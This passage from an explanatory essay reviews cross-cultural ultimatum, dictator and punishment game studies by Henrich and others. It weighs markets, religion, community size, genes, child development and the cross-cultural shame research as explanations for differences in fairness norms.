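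The Orma also played a public goods game, in which each member of a small group receives some money and may put any part of it into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half or doubles it, then divides it equally among all the players. Each player earns most by contributing nothing and sharing in what the others give. The Orma immediately likened the game to the *harambee*, a collection that their communities hold to pay for a school or a road, and called it "the harambee game". They gave 58% of their money on average, and a quarter of them gave everything.

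A more telling comparison is between the Achuar and the Quichua, who live together in one settlement in Ecuador and often intermarry. The researcher paired players from the two groups at random, so proposers from both faced the same mix of responders. The Achuar offered 43% of the stake on average and the Quichua 25%. Differences in climate, the local economy or the real risk of rejection can't easily explain this gap, though there were only about fifteen proposers from each group.

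Some groups with very different traditions played alike. Mongols and Kazakhs in Mongolia made similar offers despite deep cultural and historical differences. The Au and Gnau also played alike, though neither group can understand the other's language.

### How much the economy explains

To look for a pattern across all the societies, Henrich and colleagues used regression, a method that finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from others. Theirs predicts a society's average offer, as a share of the stake, from the two rankings:

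average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × payoff to cooperation + 0.012 × market integration

For Lamalera, with rankings of 7 and 9, the formula gives 0.261 + 0.147 + 0.108 = 0.516, a predicted offer of about 52%. The actual average was 57%. For the Machiguenga, the formula predicts about 34%, and they offered 26%.

Together, the two rankings account for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies, which is a lot for two rough measures. Individual offers also differed a great deal within societies, and a proposer's group accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Age, sex, education and relative wealth had no consistent effect.

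In 2001, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, an earlier paper from the same project, that payoffs to cooperation and market integration explained 68% of the variation. The 2005 figure of 47% is lower partly because it includes a small statistical penalty for using two predictors, but with seventeen groups in the analysis, the same penalty would lower 68% only to about 63%. The main reason is probably that the 2005 paper used a different measure of market integration, the one that averages in settlement size and political complexity. The researchers had also revised some of the data. For example, the average Aché offer fell from 51% to 48%, and Quichua rejections went from two in 13 games to none in 14. The 2005 figure is the better one to quote because it comes from the fuller analysis, although any estimate from so few groups is rough.

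The link between markets and higher offers appears when whole societies are compared, but it mostly disappears within each society. In six of the seven societies where researchers checked, people who worked for wages made about the same ultimatum offers as neighbours who didn't. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, offers varied from village to village, but a village's distance from the nearest market town made no difference. A fairness norm shared by a whole community could explain this, since someone who never sells anything still learns from neighbours who do. The pattern would also fit if markets weren't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether markets encourage generous offers or generous people are better at building markets.

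### The second project

The first project gave its fieldworkers guidelines instead of a fixed script, which Ensminger and Henrich later called a mistake. For the second, they wrote standard instructions, tests and interviews, and replaced the ranking of markets with a measurement. Researchers asked each household what it ate and calculated the share of calories it had bought rather than grown, hunted or fished. This share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra, Ghana, and in rural Missouri.

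*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, by Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), reported the main results from 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new to the project. The stake was always one day's local wage. People played the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a third-party punishment game. In the third game, one player divides the stake with a second, who has no say. A third player watches and has her own money, equal to half the stake. She can give up a fifth of it to punish the first player, who then loses three times that amount.

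Suppose the divider keeps 90 of the 100 dollars and gives away 10. If the onlooker does nothing, she goes home with 50 dollars. If she spends 10 on punishment, she goes home with 40 and the divider with 60. She gains nothing by punishing, and the division didn't hurt her. Her motive fits Haidt's quick test for a moral emotion well, because *Homo economicus* would never pay to punish.

In all three games, people offered more where communities bought more of their food. They also tended to offer more if they belonged to a world religion, which here meant Christianity or Islam. A person who follows a world religion in a community that buys all of its food is predicted to offer more than one who follows a local religion in a community that buys none. The difference is about 23 percentage points in the dictator game, 20 in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third-party punishment game.

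In the ultimatum game, each percentage point of a community's calories that people buy adds 0.098 percentage points to the predicted offer, and following a world religion adds 10.4. For example, someone who follows a local religion in a community with no market might offer 25% of the stake, the lowest average in the study. For an otherwise similar person who follows a world religion and lives where people buy all their food, the predicted offer is 25 + (0.098 × 100) + 10.4, or about 45%, which is roughly what a typical student offers.

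More than half of that increase comes from religion, for which the evidence is much weaker. On average, 89% of participants belonged to a world religion, and the rest were concentrated in a few places. When the researchers allowed for differences between continents, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, and they call any conclusion about it tentative. The effect of markets remained after the same adjustment, so it is safer to claim only the increases that markets predict by themselves, which are about 17, 10 and 11 points in the three games.

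As in the first project, the averages hide a lot of variation between individuals. Market integration explained 52% of the variation between populations in average dictator offers. But market integration, religion and several other characteristics of each person together explained only 10 to 14% of the variation in individual offers.

Papua New Guinea again did not fit the theory well. The Au bought just 1% of their calories but still made fairly high offers, and leaving them out would have raised the 52% to 71%. The researchers deliberately added a second population from the region, the Sursurunga, knowing that it might count against their theory, and it did. The result suggests that markets are only one of several things that can lead to generous offers.

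### Punishment and the size of communities

The second project also changed how responders played. Before learning the real offer, each responder said whether she would accept or reject each possible offer, including zero. Onlookers in the third-party game likewise said which offers they would punish. This gave the researchers information about responses to very low offers, which proposers seldom make.

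Henrich and colleagues then found the lowest offer that each player would leave unpunished. This threshold rose sharply with community size. With other variables held at their averages, their model predicts that the most common threshold is zero in a community of 50 people, where a player with that threshold punishes no offer, and half the stake in a community of 5,000.

The researchers expected this pattern. In a small village, everybody soon hears who is stingy, and people can refuse to help that person later while losing little themselves. In a town, gossip doesn't reach everyone, so the norm survives only if people are willing to punish strangers even when they lose something by doing it. *Fairness Without Punishment*, by Henrich and Henrich, describes two Fijian villages where people punished much less than American students did, and most accepted even an offer of zero.

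The Hadza in the first project fit the pattern less well. They lived in small camps but rejected about a quarter of all offers, more than most of the other societies did. Perhaps people used to pressing reluctant hunters for meat are quick to punish in any setting, or perhaps the first project's looser procedures contributed to the high rejection rate.

In these experiments, fairness seems to involve at least two habits, generosity and willingness to punish, which a society can have in different amounts. People in market communities offered more, but they were no more willing to punish. In the ultimatum game, they were somewhat less willing once the researchers accounted for community size. Fear of punishment therefore doesn't seem to explain their higher offers, and the effect of markets on offers stayed the same when the researchers accounted for each population's average threshold for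 punishing.

### Where self-interest failed

Despite this variety, no society in either project behaved as the theory of pure self-interest predicts. In the first project, hardly anyone in any society offered the smallest possible amount.

Responders came closer than proposers to maximising their money. In about half of the fifteen societies, they accepted nearly every offer. In some of these societies, this is weak evidence because nobody received a low offer. But almost half of the Tsimane offers were at or below 30% of the stake, and responders accepted every one.

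Generous offers could still be selfish if proposers feared rejection. To check, Henrich and colleagues estimated which offer would have earned proposers in each society the most money, given how often responders there rejected offers of each size. The average offer was higher than this in every society for which they could make the estimate, though in about half of these societies the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

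Ordinary caution about risk doesn't explain the gap. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, the mildest case, proposers would have to be so cautious that they valued a 50% chance of winning $9 at 4 cents. Pessimism is a better explanation, because proposers couldn't know how often responders would reject offers. If they assumed the worst, self-interest alone might have led many of them to offer about what they did.

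The dictator game avoids this problem because nobody can reject the gift. In the first project, the Hadza gave away 20% of the stake on average, the Orma 31% and the Tsimane 32%. Few or none of the players in these societies kept everything, which is the most common choice among students. In the second project, average gifts ranged from 26% to 47%. Some players may have doubted that their choices were anonymous, but the Orma and the Samburu, another Kenyan people, were just as generous in a version where not even the experimenter could see who gave what.

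Some willingness to give money to an unknown neighbour appeared in every society studied, but its strength varied widely. This is compatible with a weak form of the content claim, in which genes incline people to share but don't fix how much. It is much harder to reconcile with a strong form, in which genes would have to fix how large a share is fair and how small an offer deserves punishment.

### How the researchers explain the results

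Henrich and colleagues set out two explanations in the 2010 paper. The first is that people evolved in small bands where almost everyone was a relative or long-term partner, and their instincts for dealing with such people misfire when they meet a stranger in an experiment. The second is that as societies grew, they developed norms for dealing with strangers, and people came to hold these norms as their own motives.

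The researchers think cultural norms explain generosity to strangers better than old instincts do. If this generosity came directly from old instincts, it should be at least as strong in small communities without markets, which probably resemble the societies of most of human history. But people in these communities showed relatively little concern about fairness towards strangers. Old instincts also don't obviously explain why offers rise with market integration or why punishment rises with community size.

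The researchers still give biology a role. They write that norms arise because people use "evolved learning mechanisms to calibrate their behavior, motivations, and beliefs" to their circumstances. In the 2005 paper, they argue that people spread into so many environments, and developed so many ways of living together, that a newborn couldn't know in advance which norms it would need. Natural selection therefore favoured an ability to learn the local ones. They call human preferences "programmable", meaning that people come to value a norm, such as treating strangers fairly, for its own sake.

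The researchers thus reject the strong content claim and accept the equipment claim, but the experiments test only the strong content claim. Every player was human and had whatever equipment humans inherit, so differences between the players' societies can't show what would happen to a learner without it. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004) write in *Overview and Synthesis* that genes may explain some of the differences between individuals in the same group, but that the differences between groups probably come entirely from economic, social or cultural causes.

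The 2005 paper cites research on children as evidence that people learn such preferences. Seven- and eight-year-olds in the United States play these games rather selfishly, and players become fairer until their early twenties. In other experiments, children copied the generosity or selfishness of an adult they had watched, and some still did so months later. Children also used the standards they had learned to judge and punish others. This matters for the equipment claim because the children were prepared to enforce the behaviour as well as copy it.

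The researchers are less sure what people bring to the game from daily life. Growing up in Lamalera might make someone more generous in general. Or a player might ask what familiar situation the game resembles and then follow the rule for that situation. In the 2001 paper, they suggest that the resemblance can trigger an emotion, so that an Au responder who receives a huge offer feels the same anxiety as when someone gives him a huge gift.

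The Orma provide one of the few tests of whether people apply norms from daily life to the games. They expect richer households to give more in a harambee, a collection for a community project such as a school. In the public goods game, which they had named after the harambee, richer players did give more, and wealth was the only measured variable that predicted contributions. In the ultimatum game, which didn't remind them of a harambee, wealth made no difference. Richer players apparently gave more in the public goods game because they had learned that wealthier people owe more to a harambee, not because they were more generous in general.

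## Whether learned norms explain the differences

The way the Orma played the harambee game is good evidence that people bring learned norms to the games, but it also makes offers harder to interpret. Two societies may make different offers because they disagree about what is fair. Or they may agree about what is fair but liken the experimenter's odd game to different situations, one to a village collection and the other to a lucky find.

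Other critics accept that the differences are real but doubt that people learned them from one another. They attribute the differences to living conditions, to an evolved psychology that responds to those conditions, or to genes.

### What the players thought they were playing

In everyday life, people rarely deal only once with a partner who stays anonymous. When an experimenter promises them such an encounter, players may not fully believe it, or may behave as they would anywhere else. *Game theory and human evolution*, a 2006 critique by Hagen and Hammerstein, argues that the experiments reveal the limits of the models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists assume. If players are following habits from ordinary life, a generous offer does not necessarily show that they have learned to care about strangers.

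Barrett and Haley, in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, describe games played in 2002 in Chinimpi, a village of about 300 people in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Gifts in the dictator game clustered at 20% and 50% of the stake, and the researchers suggest several reasons. Some players may have seen the money as a public windfall that they ought to share, and others as a private gift. Players may also have differed in how much they trusted the promise of anonymity or felt bound by norms of fairness. One player, who knew that the researchers were comparing cultures, wanted the Shuar to look generous.

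If both games measured a stable taste for fairness, people who gave a lot in the dictator game should also have made high offers in the ultimatum game. Barrett and Haley found no significant link between the two, although with about twenty players they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Daily life in Chinimpi suggests that a norm of cooperation can cover some kinds of joint work and not others. Villagers who skip a *minga*, a communal work party for jobs like clearing a football field, damage their reputations. But when the World Bank paid for a sugar cane mill, villagers modelled a growers' cooperative on the minga, and it collapsed within a year. Barrett and Haley attribute much of the failure to the outsiders who built the mill and left, but they also suspect that the Shuar had no norms for running a business together. Players might therefore look more cooperative in a game that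 reminded them of a minga than in one that reminded them of a business.

*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026) challenges the philosopher Francesco Guala's comparison of the ultimatum game to a portable thermometer. A thermometer works the same way on the coast and on a high plateau, so a traveler can use it to compare the boiling point of water in the two places. Scientists made such comparisons possible by refining the thermometer and the concept of temperature together. Jiménez-Buedo argues that researchers who use the games have made no comparable effort. They use the same game to measure altruism, generosity or sensitivity to norms, and often define none of these. Henrich attributed the low offers of the Machiguenga in Peru partly to how they understood the game. If they understood it differently from the players in Los Angeles, it isn't clear that the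 game measured the same thing in both places. Jiménez-Buedo still thinks the games are useful for testing hypotheses.

The differences between communities remained when researchers used better procedures. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) describes how the second cross-cultural project responded to criticism of the first. Translators put the scripts into each local language, and other translators put them back into English as a check. The researchers chose adults at random from each community and tested each one privately. Average ultimatum game offers still ranged from 25% among the Maragoli of Kenya to 51% among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea.

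Barr and colleagues also asked whether a single preference, for equal outcomes over unequal ones, could explain how people in each society behaved across all three games. It mostly could, which would be unlikely if each game had merely reminded each society of something different. The exceptions included a few players who seemed to use the games to send a message about themselves.

Players also seem to take anonymity seriously. In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 632 villagers in Sierra Leone to versions of the ultimatum game in which neither player, one player or both players were identifiable. Average offers rose when proposers knew who the responder was. If proposers had ignored the promise of anonymity, identifying the responder should have made no difference.

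Researchers can also ask people about norms directly. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports on a different two-player game, played by 101,123 people in 125 countries, about two-thirds of whom cooperated. People's views of what one ought to do helped predict their choices, as did their preferences and their beliefs about whether others would cooperate. How much each factor mattered varied between countries, in ways that correlated with the countries' history and culture.

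It is less clear that the games show how people treat each other outside the experiment. According to *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, earlier studies in small-scale societies found that behavior in anonymous games corresponded little to real-life cooperation. Behavior in games where people knew who would receive what matched it more closely.

So the measurement objection is a good reason not to rank societies by how fair they are. It is a weaker argument against cultural transmission, because the associations that players bring to a game are often learned too, as knowledge of harambee is.

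### Villages of one people

If a whole people shares a fairness norm, its villages should play economic games similarly. Lamba and Mace tested this in a 2011 study of the Pahari Korwa of India, in which villagers played a public goods game with money and another game with salt. Differences between villages accounted for about 4% of the variation in contributions to the money game, and differences between people in the same village accounted for the rest. Lamba and Mace considered this comparable to the first cross-cultural project, in which a proposer's society accounted for about 12% of the variation in ultimatum game offers. They concluded that demography and ecology may drive differences that other researchers had attributed to culture.

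Two years later, they reported on ultimatum games with the same people. Half the money was the most common offer overall, according to The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014), but some villages offered around 30% and others as much as 70%. That range is wider than the range of average offers across the fifteen societies in the first project, though each village's figure comes from few players and so varies more by chance. Responders accepted nearly every offer, from 5% to 80% of the money, and refused only five. If villages that share a language and traditions can differ this much, traditions may not explain why whole peoples differ.

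Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the 2011 study in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (2012). They pointed out that 12 is three times 4. Their second project also allowed a direct comparison, because most of its sites included several communities. Differences between sites accounted for 23.5% of the variation in individual ultimatum offers, and differences between communities within a site accounted for only 3%. For the smallest offer a responder would accept, the figures were 29.5% and 1.8%. In these data, villages of the same people resembled one another much more than they resembled villages elsewhere.

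They also objected to comparing different games. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, villages accounted for 27% of the variation in a public goods game but only 13% in the ultimatum game, so the choice of game can roughly double the share of variation attributed to villages. The objection is reasonable for the 2011 study but doesn't apply to the later one, which used the ultimatum game. The Tsimane figures also slightly support Lamba and Mace, because they show that villages of one people can differ quite a lot.

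Lamba and Mace's evidence that demography causes the differences is weaker. In the money game, contributions were associated with a player's age and the number of people the player invited to a festival. In the salt game, they were associated with the number of adult sisters a player had and the size of the community. Lamba and Mace had tried dozens of variables, so a few would look important by chance. It is also hard to see why sisters should matter when people divide salt but not money.

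Another study gives the demographic explanation some support. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* reports that cooperation in games played by 720 people in 36 villages was related to how often women move away from their families. But whether a bride moves in with her husband's family is itself a custom, so the result doesn't separate demography from culture.

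The two sides also mean different things by culture. Lamba and Mace looked for norms that a whole people shares. Henrich and colleagues think people learn what to do in particular situations and weigh this against self-interest and family ties, and that norms can change to suit an environment. This view is more realistic but harder to test, because if offers track the environment, the norms may have adapted to it, and if they don't, the norms may have stayed the same. A fair test has to compare peoples with different traditions who live under the same conditions.

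Paciotti and Hadley came close to this in 2003, when they compared two ethnic groups in the same part of south-western Tanzania. The Sukuma made more generous ultimatum offers than their Pimbwe neighbours. Paciotti and Hadley linked the difference to Sukuma institutions for cooperating and settling disputes, which reach well beyond the village. Climate and distance from a city can't explain the gap, but livelihood might, since the Sukuma keep far more cattle. The Achuar and Quichua, who share a settlement, are a closer match, and their offers also differed sharply.

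Mathew and Perreault compared 172 Native American societies in western North America to weigh the influence of tradition against that of environment. They concluded that people acquire their behaviour mainly by social learning over many generations. Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies*, criticised the study's modelling of the data.

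After Zimbabwe's land reform of the 1980s, some farmers moved to new villages, where they lived among fewer relatives, while others from the same population stayed in traditional ones. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* reanalyses ultimatum games with 234 of these villagers and finds that play was fairer in the resettled villages. The settlers may have developed new norms for living among non-relatives, or people may simply behave differently when fewer of their neighbours are kin, without any new norm.

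### Evolved responses to local conditions

Settlers who behave differently without a new norm would be a case of evoked culture, and the Ik of Uganda may be another. They became notorious for selfishness after the anthropologist Colin Turnbull published a book about them in 1972. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, argue that Turnbull's observations may well have been accurate, but that he made them during a severe famine. The Ik shared again once they had enough, and in recent dictator games they gave about as much as the worldwide average.

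Hardship may matter in rich countries too. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran the dictator game with randomly selected residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne, England. On average, people in the affluent neighbourhood gave away close to half of the money, while people in the deprived one gave close to a tenth. This gap is wider than the one between the most and least generous societies in the second cross-cultural project.

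Neither case rules out learned norms. The Ik have customs that encourage sharing, and people may keep believing in a norm while they are too hungry to follow it. Newcastle residents might be responding directly to poverty, or they might have learned from their neighbours how far to trust strangers. Still, the Ik show that a people's behaviour can change a great deal without their traditions being replaced.

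An evolved psychology might also explain why people are generous to strangers at all. Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby (2011) simulated the evolution of agents that met some partners once and others repeatedly, and could never be sure which were which. Selection favoured agents that cooperated even when a meeting looked like a one-off.

Suppose, for example, that a person loses 1 unit by helping a stranger, and that a stranger who stays around will return favours worth 21 units, for a net gain of 20. If there is only a 10% chance that the stranger will stay, helping still gains 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units on average. Helping leads to an average loss only when the chance falls below 1 in 21, or about 5%. Someone with this psychology would give money away in a dictator game even if she was fairly sure that she would never meet the other player.

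She would lose money in the experiment, but that doesn't make the habit a mistake in general. The psychologist Price makes this point in a review of books on human cooperation, arguing that the games don't resemble the encounters in which our ancestors cooperated. A similar argument may apply to rejections. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, suggest that natural selection can favour "rationally irrational" behaviour in the ultimatum game. This would make a responder's threat to refuse low offers believable.

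These arguments help to explain why people in every society give something, but not yet why people in some societies give so much more than people in others. To explain that difference, the evolved psychology would have to adjust to local conditions, such as the chance of meeting someone again. But that chance is highest in small villages, and people in small communities without markets tended to offer less.

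A defender could answer that in a market town a stranger may become a customer or an employer, while a villager who grows her own food has little to gain from strangers. Barrett and Haley suggest a similar explanation for the Shuar, though they call it speculative. Players who often worked for wages gave more in the dictator game, perhaps because they were used to starting profitable relationships with a show of goodwill.

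Differences between neighbouring groups are harder for the evoked account to explain. The Shuar sometimes live in the same villages as the Quichua, in much the same economic circumstances, but their language and customs are close to those of the Achuar. The Shuar's average ultimatum offer, 37%, was closer to the Achuar average than to the Quichua one. The samples were small and came from different villages, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the Quichua also have a local reputation for being shrewder in the market than the Achuar, which should have made Quichua offers higher if the market theory fully explained the differences.

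An inherited response to scarcity or strangers could plausibly make people more or less generous, but it is much less clear how it would produce a specific custom, such as the Au habit of refusing very large gifts.

### Genes and the Swedish twins

Wallace and colleagues (2007) had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins behave more alike than fraternal ones, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. Wallace and colleagues estimated that genetic differences explained a substantial part of the variation in which offers people rejected, and that growing up in the same home mattered little.

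Heritability is the share of the variation within one population that is due to genetic differences. It doesn't show why two populations differ, so it isn't evidence against learned norms as the explanation.

To see why, suppose a village's norm is to refuse anything below 20% of the stake. Half of the villagers carry a gene variant that makes them touchier and raises their personal minimum by 5 percentage points. The other half carry a variant that lowers it by 5. Personal experience, independently of genes, also shifts the minimum by 5 points, up for half of the villagers and down for the rest. A quarter of the villagers then have a minimum of 10%, half have 20%, and a quarter have 30%. Genes and experience contribute equally to this variation, so heritability is 50%.

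A second village has the same mix of genes, but its norm is 40%. The minimums there are 30%, 40%, 40% and 50%, and heritability is again 50%. The average minimum is 20 percentage points higher than in the first village, and none of that difference is genetic.

Suppose instead that both villages have the 20% norm, but everyone in the second village carries another gene that adds 20 points and nobody in the first village does. The minimums are the same as before. Heritability is still 50% in each village, because a gene that everyone carries can't make villagers differ from one another. But genes now explain the whole gap between the villages. A twin study in either village would give the same result in both cases.

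The small effect of the home has a similar explanation. All the twins grew up in Sweden, and a norm that every Swedish household teaches can't make one pair of twins differ from another. The twin study therefore can't detect the learning that would matter most for differences between societies.

Culture can also change heritability by hiding genetic differences or bringing them out. If the first village began to shame anyone who accepted less than half, touchy and easy-going people would all demand half. Heritability would fall to about zero without any change in the villagers' genes. *Differential application of cultural practices at the family and individual levels* (2022) extends this problem to families and individuals.

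Other evidence makes genes an unlikely cause of the differences between neighbouring peoples. Discover's *Born to conform* explains that even a little migration quickly evens out gene frequencies in adjacent groups, while new groups with distinctive cultures can emerge very fast. The Achuar and Quichua intermarry, so large genetic differences between them would be hard to maintain. To compare the two peoples' genes for fairness directly, researchers would need to know which genes affect it. Liu and Lu (2016) used simulations in *Gene–culture interaction and the evolution of the human sense of fairness* because nobody could identify such genes.

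### How children come to differ

If people learn how to share from those around them, children in different societies should share in fairly similar ways at first and differ more as they learn the local norms. *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (House, Silk and colleagues, 2013) studied 326 children and 120 adults in six societies, including foragers, herders and city dwellers. In such studies, differences between societies usually begin to widen when children are about seven to ten years old.

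House and Silk then led a larger study in eight societies, published in 2020. According to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019), children in all of them began to adopt the cooperative norms of the adults around them during a similar period of childhood. The researchers also presented children with unfamiliar norms. Children became more responsive to these at about the same ages in every society, which was also when their sharing began to differ between societies. One would expect this if the ability to adopt a norm develops in much the same way everywhere and the norms themselves come from the community.

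In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) tested fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty in 413 children aged 5 to 13 from the urban United States, Canada, Peru, rural Uganda and the Shuar of Ecuador. They also asked 163 other children and 86 adults from the same communities what a person ought to do, to compare the tested children's behaviour with local opinion.

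Boston College reports that the younger children tended to be self-interested in every society. In middle childhood, both the children's behaviour and their views of what is right tended to move towards the norms of their own community, though the match was far from perfect. Some children took as much as they could, some generally cooperated, and some based their choice on what their partner did. The share of children using each strategy changed with age and differed between societies.

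In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied how this learning happens among two peoples who live side by side in villages in the Republic of the Congo. Among the BaYaka, who are foragers, anyone may demand a portion of what another person has, and the owner is obliged to give it. The Bandongo, who fish and farm, treat resources as family property and keep track of debts.

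Adults from the two groups differed in how they remembered learning to share. Of 35 Bandongo, 22 said that someone had taught them how to share within their own group. One woman recalled that when she cooked a meal and ate it all herself, her father explained that she should give some to others, even if only a little. Of 31 BaYaka, 24 said they had learned by watching and imitating. The researchers think that rules with more conditions, like those of the Bandongo, may need more explanation. Childhood memories are an imperfect guide, though. No BaYaka adult mentioned learning through errands, but the researchers had seen adults send children to other households with plates of food every evening.

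The study also included a simple dictator game, in which 179 children and adults could keep two sweets or give one to an anonymous person. The researchers had expected children to learn norms for sharing within their own group before norms for sharing with the other group. They found no evidence of this and concluded that children acquire both by middle childhood.

The game is weak evidence for that conclusion because there was so little change to detect. The statistical model estimated a starting rate of sharing, before any socialisation, of 42%. Adults shared between 36% and 45% of the time, depending on their own group and the recipient's. Among the BaYaka, the rate fell from 42% to 40% by adulthood. The model also estimated the age at which children had completed 95% of the change, but these estimates were very uncertain because the changes were so small. The averages fell between 11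 and 14 years, with margins of error that ran from about 5 to 20.

The game also didn't detect a difference that is plain in daily life. BaYaka adults have a strong duty to share, but they gave a sweet to another BaYaka 40% of the time, while Bandongo adults gave one to another Bandongo 45% of the time. Perhaps a game with two sweets and an anonymous stranger doesn't resemble what either people means by sharing. This study therefore strengthens the worry about measurement.

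The developmental studies are the strongest evidence against the idea that genes fix what each society finds fair. They don't refute it by themselves, because genes can take effect late in development, as those for beards do. But it would be an odd coincidence if genes that differed between societies took effect just when children everywhere become more responsive to norms.

Evoked culture is a better explanation. As children grow up, they find out how plentiful food is and how often they deal with strangers, and an evolved response to these conditions could make them behave like the local adults without anyone teaching them. But this explains less well the experiments in which only the norm changes. In one study that Lew-Levy and colleagues describe, German six- to nine-year-olds shared more when an experimenter told them to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they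 wished. Ecology and demography may still explain why a community settled on one norm and not another.

A more decisive test would place children among people with different norms and see which norms they adopt. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite research that comes close to this, in which Machiguenga (also spelled Matsigenka) children in Peru adopted the norms of their Mestizo neighbours after spending a long time with them, mostly at school. The children's genes had not changed, but school also changes a child's prospects, so an evoked response remains possible. Still, it is simpler to suppose that they learned the norms from the people they met there.

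## Whether moral emotions vary as well as norms

The games record what people offer and refuse, but the genetic framing is about what people feel. Norms can vary without feelings varying too, since two societies could share the same anger and differ only in what provokes it. In a country where people queue, someone who pushes in angers everybody behind him. The same act annoys no one where nobody queues, but we wouldn't conclude that people there can't get angry.

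Differences in fairness norms do not undermine the early argument about shared emotions if cultures vary only in what triggers those emotions. But if the emotions themselves vary, culture shapes human psychology more deeply than that argument assumed.

### One low offer and three responders

Suppose Laura, Marta and Elena live in different places and each gets an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 in the ultimatum game. Each refuses if her anger outweighs the money.

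Laura lives in Los Angeles and thinks she is due 5 dollars. For every dollar she falls short, she gets angry enough to give up a dollar to punish the proposer. An offer of 2 dollars leaves her 3 short, so she would give up 3 dollars to punish the proposer. Refusing loses her only 2, so she refuses. She would refuse any offer under 2.50, which is about the point below which Henrich's graduate students refused.

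Marta lives in a village where nobody expects much from another person's windfall. She gets as angry as Laura does when she receives less than she thinks she is due, but she thinks she is due only 2 dollars. She is getting at least that much, so she takes the money.

Elena lives in another village and, like Laura, thinks she is due 5 dollars. But her anger is weaker, and each missing dollar bothers her only 25 cents' worth. Being 3 dollars short bothers her 75 cents' worth, so she takes the 2 dollars.

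Marta and Elena would both refuse any offer under 1 dollar and accept any offer above it. An experimenter who recorded their answers to every possible offer would find no difference between them, although Marta feels the same anger as Laura with a different trigger and Elena doesn't. Elena might even feel a different emotion, such as shame at being worth so little to the proposer, and take the money to get the encounter over with.

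To tell them apart, a researcher could ask what each woman thinks she is due, and then find something that violates Marta's own standards, such as a neighbour stealing from her garden. If Marta has the same emotion as Laura, the theft should make her as angry as a comparable wrong makes Laura, and as willing to pay to punish it. Elena should react weakly to theft too. It would be better to test many different wrongs and check whether the relationship between how badly people think they were treated and what they feel and do is the same in each society.

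The Machiguenga who told Henrich they didn't feel cheated sound more like Marta than Elena. But the games didn't show whether other wrongs anger the Machiguenga as much as they anger people in Los Angeles.

Societies may also differ in how often they put people in situations that provoke a given emotion. *Emotions in "the world"*, a study of anger and shame in the United States and Belgium, builds on an earlier finding that Americans thought the most infuriating situations came up relatively often in their society and the most shameful ones relatively rarely. Americans may simply get more practice at anger than at shame, which a visitor might mistake for a stronger capacity for anger.

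### Shame in fifteen communities

Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) carried out something close to this test for shame in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*. They started from a theory that shame is an evolved warning signal. People in small groups depend on one another's help, so someone who steals food may lose more in goodwill than the food is worth. Shame should therefore be about as strong as the contempt an act would provoke. If it is too weak, people ruin their reputations, and if it is too strong, they give up things they could safely have done.

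The researchers recruited 899 people in 15 small-scale communities, including the Shuar of Ecuador, the Ik of Uganda, herders in Mongolia and fishing communities in Japan. They wrote 12 short descriptions of people whom others might look down on, such as someone who steals from the community, is lazy or is ugly. Some participants rated how negatively they would view such a person, and others rated how much shame they would feel if the description applied to them. Because no one gave both ratings, participants could not make their own answers match.

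In every community, the descriptions that attracted the most contempt also produced the most shame. The correlation between the two averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and the lowest was 0.69. Shame also matched the contempt of other communities, but less closely, with an average correlation of 0.69 and a range from 0.21 to 0.95. One would expect this if people everywhere share an emotion that adjusts to local opinion. The researchers say such emotions have "open parameters" that the local environment sets.

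The agreement between communities partly reflects how the researchers worded the descriptions. They wrote "He is lazy" instead of "He fishes only once a week" so that each listener could apply the local standard of laziness. This sensibly holds the trigger constant, but it means the study can't show how much triggers differ. The researchers acknowledge that shame would match foreign opinion less well for acts that only some cultures condemn.

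Someone who knows what the neighbours despise could also rate an act as shameful without feeling any shame. In an earlier study in the United States, India and Israel, ratings of sadness and anxiety did not follow other people's contempt the way ratings of shame did. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means participants weren't just giving high scores to anything bad. High correlations are also easier to get when some acts are trivial and others disgraceful, so Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023), in *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, tested Americans and Indians on acts that were about equally disgraceful. They concluded that shame tracks contempt closely even then.

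The evidence that natural selection produced this match is weaker. Distance, language and religion did not explain the agreement between communities, so the communities are unlikely to have all got it from one another. According to UC Santa Barbara's *The Universality of Shame*, the team reasoned that if shame were a cultural invention like the alphabet, it would be present in some places and absent in others. But, as with tool use, a trait can be universal without being inborn. Children in any village could learn from experience that their neighbours' contempt can harm them, and come to dread it.

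### Reading emotions in photographs

Researchers have looked for shared emotions mainly in facial expressions. Yudkowsky's claim that expressions are the same everywhere comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review, describes how Ekman asked people from a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show, for example, how they would look if their child had died. Americans identified their expressions well, and the group reliably recognised expressions that Americans posed.

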